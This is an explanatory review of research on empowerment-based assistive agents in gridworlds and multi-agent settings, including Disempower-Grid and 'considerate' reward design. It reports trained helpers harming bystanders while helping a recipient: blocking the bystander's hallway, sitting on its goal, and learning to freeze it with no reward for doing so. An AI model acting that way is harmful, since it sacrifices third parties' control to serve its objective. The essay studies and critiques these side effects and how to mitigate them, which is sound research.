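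Suppose a recipient and a bystander each have three cells to themselves, with a doorway to three more, and a box blocks the recipient's doorway. If the helper pushes the box into a corner, the recipient can reach six cells, and its empowerment rises from 1.58 to 2.58 bits. If the helper pushes it into the bystander's doorway, the recipient gains just as much, but the bystander's empowerment falls from 2.58 to 1.58 bits. A helper rewarded only for the recipient's empowerment has no reason to prefer the corner, and will block the bystander's doorway if that doorway is one step nearer.

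### Measuring what the bystander loses

Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted:

$$J_B(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B^H(S_t; \pi_A)\right],$$

where $\pi_A$ is the helper's policy and $E_B^H$ is the bystander's effective empowerment over $H$ steps. The disempowerment that the helper causes is the difference between this total under a reference policy and under the policy the helper learned:

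$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

The helper disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero. For example, if the bystander has 1.2 bits of empowerment at every step with the reference helper and 0.9 bits with the trained one, the disempowerment over a 50-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$ is 11.8 bits.

This measure can detect a loss that a count of reachable states would miss. If the helper takes over a door and opens it at random times, the bystander can still get out eventually, but its own actions have less effect on whether it does.

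Like empowerment in general, the measure does not depend on which options the bystander wants. If the helper parks a box on one of the 13 cells within two steps of a bystander on an open grid, the bystander's empowerment falls only from 3.70 to 3.58 bits, even if that cell was its goal. Blocking a passage the bystander never meant to use may reduce its empowerment far more.

The definition of effective empowerment depends on the helper's learned policy, but Yang and colleagues estimate it with simulations in which every agent, including the helper, moves at random. The learned policy therefore affects the estimate only through the positions it brings about. A helper that always shut a door as the bystander approached would reduce the bystander's effective empowerment under the definition, but the simulations would miss this habit because they replace the helper's policy with random moves.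 The estimate also covers only the bystander's first action. With five actions to choose from, it cannot exceed 2.32 bits, however far the bystander could get by planning all its steps.

### A theorem about trade-offs

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which a helper disempowers the bystander. Let $Q_i(s,a;\pi)$ be the total effective empowerment that agent $i$ can expect if the helper takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They compare each action by the trained helper with what the reference helper would achieve from the same state. The recipient's gain and the bystander's loss are

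$$g_U(s,a) = Q_U(s,a;\pi_A) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, Q_U(s,a';\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$\ell_B(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, Q_B(s,a';\pi_{\text{ref}}) - Q_B(s,a;\pi_A).$$

An action is a trade-off if the recipient gains at least some positive amount $\delta_U$ and the bystander loses at least some positive amount $\delta_B$. Let $\mathcal{H}(s)$ be the set of such actions in state $s$, and let $d(s)$ be the discounted number of times the trained helper visits that state. The next quantity measures how much more often the trained helper chooses trade-offs than the reference helper would:

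$$\eta = \sum_s d(s)\,\big[\pi_A(\mathcal{H}(s) \mid s) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{H}(s) \mid s)\big]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. If the bystander's gains from everything else the helper does are at most $\varepsilon$, the theorem is that

$$\eta\,\delta_B > \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_B > 0.$$

Suppose the helper spends ten discounted steps in states where a trade-off is available, and chooses it with probability 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the reference helper. Then $\eta$ is 7. If the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits from each trade-off, it loses at least 3.5 bits in total, and the helper disempowers it unless the helper's other actions give back at least that much.

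But the condition as stated appears to count some losses more than once. Suppose the helper walks three steps to a box and then pushes it into the bystander's doorway, so that the bystander loses 2 bits over the rest of the episode. Since $Q_B$ includes everything that happens later, each step of the walk already counts as a trade-off in which the bystander loses 2 bits compared with a reference helper that stands still. Ignoring discounting, the losses counted for the four actions add up to 8 bits. If the helper had earlier gained the bystander 5 bits, the condition would be met, because 8 is more than 5, even though the bystander would be 3 bits better off than with the reference helper.

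Even with that repaired, the theorem would mainly tally harms and benefits, showing that the bystander ends up worse off if the helper's harmful trade-offs outweigh the good it does. It does not predict whether training will produce such a helper. To address that question, Yang and colleagues point to bottlenecks that the helper can control, such as a corridor that only one agent can use at a time, and turn to experiments.

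### How often helpers disempowered a bystander

Yang and colleagues built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid. In the main experiments, the grids are 5 by 5 cells and the horizon is 3 steps. The recipient and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal, which then reappears elsewhere. Neither can move boxes or walk through them. Some helpers walk around and move boxes next to them, while others have no body and can move any box. Some helpers can also freeze the bystander. The helper learns by PPO over 1.25 million steps, and the other two agents follow the shortest path to their goals.

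A program generates the layouts. It starts the recipient in a cell with few free neighbours, puts boxes beside it, and then places any remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The recipient therefore needs help from the start, and the bystander doesn't.

Yang and colleagues tried helpers with four sets of capabilities, each with two objectives. One objective was the recipient's empowerment. The other, goal inference, was to make the recipient likely to reach its goal. The rates are the share of layouts in which the helper disempowered the bystander:

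| Helper's objective | Lowest rate among the four capabilities | Highest rate among the four capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's empowerment | 27% | 56% |
| Goal inference | 49% | 96% |

More capable helpers did not always do more harm. The amount of harm depended heavily on the objective, even on identical layouts, so the walls and boxes cannot be the only cause.

The rates are higher for goal inference even though it takes the recipient's goal into account. According to the appendix, the helper that maximises the recipient's chance of reaching its goal also observes that goal, so it seems closer to a supervised baseline than to a helper that has to infer the goal. Its rates may be higher because it only has to keep one route clear and can leave boxes anywhere else. A helper trained to give the recipient many places to go has to keep more of the grid clear, and the bystander can use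 that space too.

The results for the empowerment objective show that a helper can disempower a bystander without being rewarded for it. They do not show that helpers usually hurt bystanders, because any fall in the bystander's empowerment counts, however small. A helper that was equally likely to raise or lower the bystander's empowerment would therefore disempower it in half of all layouts. A rate of 96 per cent, however, is hard to explain as helpers moving boxes with no consistent effect.

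Bystanders lost control in four ways. Sometimes a box or the helper sat on the bystander's goal, or a box narrowed a passage it needed. Some helpers left the bystander trapped, and some froze it.

In one example from the first version of the study, from November 2025, the helper frees the recipient by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the hallway the bystander would have used to leave. The recipient would have done equally well if the helper had stepped aside. The helper could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did. A second helper that could push boxes but not pull them helped the recipient less and harmed the bystander about as much. Limiting what a helper can do therefore does not reliably protect bystanders, since the limit may remove the actions that would have undone the harm.

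Freezing is the most worrying case because it has no obvious use in helping someone. In the first version, a freeze lasted four steps, and the helper used it more often as training went on, although its only reward was the recipient's empowerment. The helper may have learned to do this because a moving bystander made the results of the recipient's actions less predictable. Suppose the recipient can step into a cell or stay where it is, and the bystander blocks that cell half the time. If the recipient picks each action equally often, the mutual information between its action and its resulting position is 0.31 bits. If the helper freezes the bystander somewhere else, this rises to 1 bit. A bystander frozen for four steps has zero empowerment over a three-step horizon.

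### The reference helper and the fixed bystander

The reference helper in these experiments moves at random. This baseline is convenient because an untrained helper behaves in roughly the same way, but it isn't the same as having no helper. Suppose the bystander has 1.0 bit with no helper, 0.8 with a random helper that keeps knocking boxes into its way, and 0.9 with the trained one. By this comparison, the trained helper has not disempowered the bystander, although the bystander would be better off without it. Conversely, if random pushes happened to open a passage for the bystander, a trained helper that left the passage closed would wrongly count as disempowering.

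The right reference point depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to let a robot into a ward would want to compare the robot with an empty corridor, whereas someone choosing between two ways of training it could compare them directly.

The bystander does not learn either. It always takes the shortest path to its goal, whatever the helper did to it before. Yang and colleagues chose this to isolate the helper's effect, and acknowledge that real people may adapt. A person might learn to leave before the helper starts work, or ask its owner to move the box. People might also stop using the hallway, and later measurements would then show little change in what they do. The finding that the harm can arise still holds, but it is hard to estimate from it how large the harm would be for people.

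### Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward

Yang and colleagues then tried to fix this problem by training the helper on $J_U + J_B$, the recipient's total plus the bystander's. They tested this on 110 layouts. A helper trained only on the recipient's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96 per cent), compared with at most 56 per cent for the same objective in the main experiments.

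The difference comes from how they chose the layouts. All 110 are variations of one hand-designed grid, the one with the hallway that a box can block. They have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and differ only in the locations of the goals and of a key that the agents must pick up first. In the four layouts without disempowerment, the goal was in the hallway, so the helper could not push the box there. The other 106 are good for testing a remedy because the problem is known to occur in them, but they all test the same kind of bottleneck.

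Yang and colleagues report that with the summed reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The appendix to the first version instead lists 51 layouts (48 per cent) where it rose and 55 where it still fell, so the two percentages may have been swapped. Either way, the changes were small. Empowerment rose by an average of 2.08 per cent over the random baseline in the first group and fell by 0.59 per cent in the second. The fall was not statistically significant, so the summed reward removed most of the harm but benefited bystanders only slightly.

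Over the 106 layouts, the recipient earned significantly less reward than with a helper devoted to it alone, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original grid, at least, both still did better than with a helper that moved at random. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this tradeoff is good, since an assistant that helps its owner less to avoid harming other people may be better aligned with society's values.

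The hallway example suggests that one agent need not lose so much for the other to gain. The helper there had an equally good way to free the recipient, so even a small weight on the bystander's empowerment should have made the helper step aside. Yang and colleagues write the more general objective $J_U + \lambda J_B$ but report the case where $\lambda = 1$. In the example with two doorways, suppose the corner is unavailable and the only way to free the recipient takes as much empowerment from the bystander as the recipient gains. With $\lambda = 1$, the helper is indifferent to whether the recipient gets out, and any smaller weight would make it help.

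A sum of empowerments also implies a particular idea of fairness. When each action has only one possible result, the sum is the logarithm of the product of the numbers of cells the two agents can reach. Giving one more cell to an agent that has only one adds 1 bit, while giving it to an agent that has 100 adds 0.014 bits. The sum therefore favours the agent with fewer cells, but it sets no minimum for either. A helper maximising the sum would completely wall in a bystander with eight cells, a loss of 3 bits, if the recipient gained 4 bits as a result.

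### Counting what others can expect to gain

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, protect other agents by a different route. They add those agents' expected future reward to the acting agent's own, instead of their empowerment. The acting agent has a task, finishes it and leaves, and then the others use the same space, as students might share a kitchen. If $r_1$ is the acting agent's task reward, its total reward on the last step, which ends in state $s'$, is

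$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 F(s').$$

On earlier steps it receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ caring coefficients. $F$ depends on a set of value functions $V$, each of which gives the return that some possible future user could expect, and on a probability $P(V)$ for each. They propose three versions:

$$F_{\text{average}} = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s'), \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \min_V V(s'),$$

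$$F_{\text{no harm}} = \sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big).$$

The second version takes the minimum only over value functions with a probability above zero. The third compares each user's prospects at the end with those in the initial state $s_0$. It penalizes the agent for making someone worse off but does not reward it for making anyone better off.

Suppose four people will each need a tool that the agent has been using. Three of them, A, B and C, live close together, and D lives further away. One point is deducted for each step a person has to walk.

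| Where the agent leaves the tool | A, B and C each get | D gets | Average | Worst | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it found it | −8 | −4 | −7 | −8 | −7 |
| Near A, B and C | −3 | −13 | −5.5 | −13 | −9.25 |
| Midway | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7.75 |

An agent that maximises the average leaves the tool near the majority, one that maximises the worst outcome leaves it midway, and one that avoids harm puts it back. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid where six agents share a doll. The best policy for the average put the doll close to most of the agents, and the best policy for the worst case minimised the distance for the furthest one. The agent that avoided harm left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one agent. Without any of these added objectives, the acting agent took the doll away with it.

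The designer can also give each agent its own caring coefficient, which sets how much weight the acting agent gives it. In one test, the shortest path to an exit crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. The acting agent crossed the garden when it gave agent 2 no weight, and walked around it when the weight was 1. With a weight of 10, it built a fence despite a 50-point penalty, because sparing agent 2 the 20 points it would lose to agent 3 then counted as 200. The fence forced agent 3 to take the longer path, even though the acting agent gave agent 3 as much weight as itself. Raising the weight on one agent can therefore leave another worse off, even when the reward includes both.

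In an earlier preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also write out a version that protects the worst-off agent:

$$F_{\text{worst-off}} = \min_i\, \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s'),$$

where $V_j^{(i)}$ is the $j$-th possible value function of agent $i$. The coefficients work as intended only if the returns are negative. If two agents each expect −4 and their weights are 1 and 2, the weighted returns are −4 and −8, so the acting agent attends to the one it cares about more. If both expect +4, the weighted returns are 4 and 8, and it attends to the one it cares about less.

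A further version comes closer to empowerment, because it counts what others will be able to do. The acting agent gets a reward for each skill that someone could still begin to use, multiplied by the probability that they will want to. In the test, five agents need a key to a mail room, but some cannot enter every room where the acting agent might leave it. With a weight of 1 on this reward, the acting agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With a weight of 5 it chose a room open to four, and with 25 it walked to the common area, which was open to all. Because the reward averages over people, including the fifth agent adds only 0.2 to the share who can use the key. At a weight of 5 that justifies only one extra step, so the person who is hardest to reach can easily be left out.

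### How much consideration helps

In the kitchen experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their average version with an agent, based on earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, that considers only its own future options. The two agents behaved alike when everyone had the same abilities. In one task, preparing food with peanuts contaminated the kitchen. One step of cleaning was enough for the acting agent, but the next cook had an allergy and needed the kitchen disinfected, which took two steps. The agent that considered only its own future did just the one-step cleaning, so the next cook could not use the kitchen. In another task the same agent, which was tall, put the salt on a high shelf, and a shorter cook needed an extra step to reach it.

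The preprint also includes a test in which two agents work at the same time, which is closer to the situation of a bystander. Both must make a box, and they share one key. The acting agent receives its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the other's:

| Weight on the second agent | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
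| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The acting agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile at a weight of 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the acting agent lets the other go first, which moves eight points from the acting agent to the other and leaves the total unchanged. In a version where the agents took turns, high weights lowered the total, because the first agent lost more points carrying heavy materials for the second than the second saved. Like the hallway example, these results support putting a small weight on the other agent, since a small weight produced nearly all the benefit.

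This approach avoids one weakness of empowerment, because it weighs a blocked goal by how much the person who wanted it loses. But the designer must supply the value functions of everyone who might use the space, or at least a distribution over them, and empowerment rewards were meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address where a realistic distribution would come from. If the distribution is wrong, the agent may harm real people while accommodating imaginary ones. Different people's returns may also be on different scales, so someone whose losses are recorded in thousands would outweigh everyone else.

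An agent that is penalized for its effects only when it finishes may also put off finishing. If the others' expected return is −20 and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty is 20 points for stopping now and about 7 for stopping ten steps later. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is possible. These conditions hold in their gridworlds but not in every task.

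### Agents whose actions are noise to one another

Options can conflict among self-interested agents as well as between helpers and bystanders. In *Empowerment*, Salge and colleagues note that when several agents each try to raise their own empowerment, the outcome depends heavily on the scenario. Sometimes one can gain only at another's expense, and sometimes selfish behaviour leaves everyone with high empowerment.

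Shah and colleagues provide a way to calculate this in continuous environments. They treat each agent's actions as a signal sent to its own future state, and the other agents' actions as interference with that signal. With a single number to control and bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, an agent's empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise} + \text{interference}}\right).$$

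If the signal has a strength of 15 and the noise a strength of 1, empowerment is 2 bits. If another agent adds interference with a strength of 4, empowerment falls to 1 bit. Any influence the other agent has on the first agent's state counts as interference, whether or not it intends to obstruct anyone.

When an agent can affect its future in several independent ways, it has to decide how to divide a limited amount of effort among them. Suppose it has 4 units of effort and two equally responsive directions, with noise levels of 1 and 3. Empowerment is highest, at 1.21 bits, if the agent puts 3 units into the first direction and 1 into the second, so that effort and noise add up to 4 in each. This is called water-filling, because the effort settles over the noise as water would over an uneven floor. If another agent's interference raises the first noise level from 1 to 7, the best choice is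 to put all 4 units into the second direction, and empowerment falls to 0.61 bits.

But that change alters the interference the first agent causes for the others, so they have reason to redistribute their own effort. Shah and colleagues repeat the calculation for each agent in turn until no agent's allocation changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could increase its empowerment by changing only its own allocation.

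These allocations describe only what the agents could do. When choosing an action, an egoistic agent picks the one that leads to the state with the highest empowerment for itself, assuming the others do nothing in that step. An altruistic agent does the same for one other agent that the designer names. The agents do not learn. The program is given the environment's equations, approximates them by linear ones near the path the system would follow without control, and computes each action as it goes. The experiments therefore indicate what behaviour such objectives favour when the calculation is roughly right, but not whether agents could learn it by trial and error.

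### Dominance, support and opposing streams

In the first environment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each agent can twist its own hinge and tries to keep control of its own angle. Standing upright gives a pendulum high empowerment, because a small push there can lead to very different positions later.

When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung itself upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright. Cooperation therefore emerged only between near equals, though neither agent had any reason to care about the other. When both stood upright, both had high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent had when it held the other down, so a strong agent would generally lose empowerment by letting a weaker one up.

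Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent altruistic, choosing its actions to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left-hand agent now reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths than it had with an egoistic partner. Increasing the right-hand agent's strength, which had previously let it dominate the left-hand agent, now widened that range further. Shah and colleagues count a pendulum as upright if it is within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical, so not all of these successes involved careful balancing.

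The second environment is a flock of 125 agents based on a standard model from physics, in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. In the new version, each agent can also steer. Without steering, the whole flock soon moves in one direction, and average empowerment falls because an agent surrounded by aligned neighbours has little control over its direction.

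With egoistic steering, empowerment stayed much higher, and the flock never agreed on a direction. It formed two streams moving in opposite directions within a single band. The usual measure of order in a flock is the length of the average direction vector, which is 1 if everyone moves the same way and close to 0 if directions are random. It is also close to 0 for two equal and opposite streams, so it can't distinguish them from random motion. The flock's members kept more control over their own direction, but this would be a failure if the flock had to travel somewhere together.

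In a final test with 100 agents, one leader steered to raise its own empowerment, and the other 99 steered to raise the leader's. The leader's empowerment increased, and it moved in the opposite direction to the rest, which all lined up with one another. Shah and colleagues describe this as the group giving up its own freedom of direction so that the leader could be different. The 99 are helpers rather than bystanders, but their loss has the same source as in the blocked hallway, because the reward depends only on one agent's control. A designer who measured only the leader's empowerment would miss this loss.
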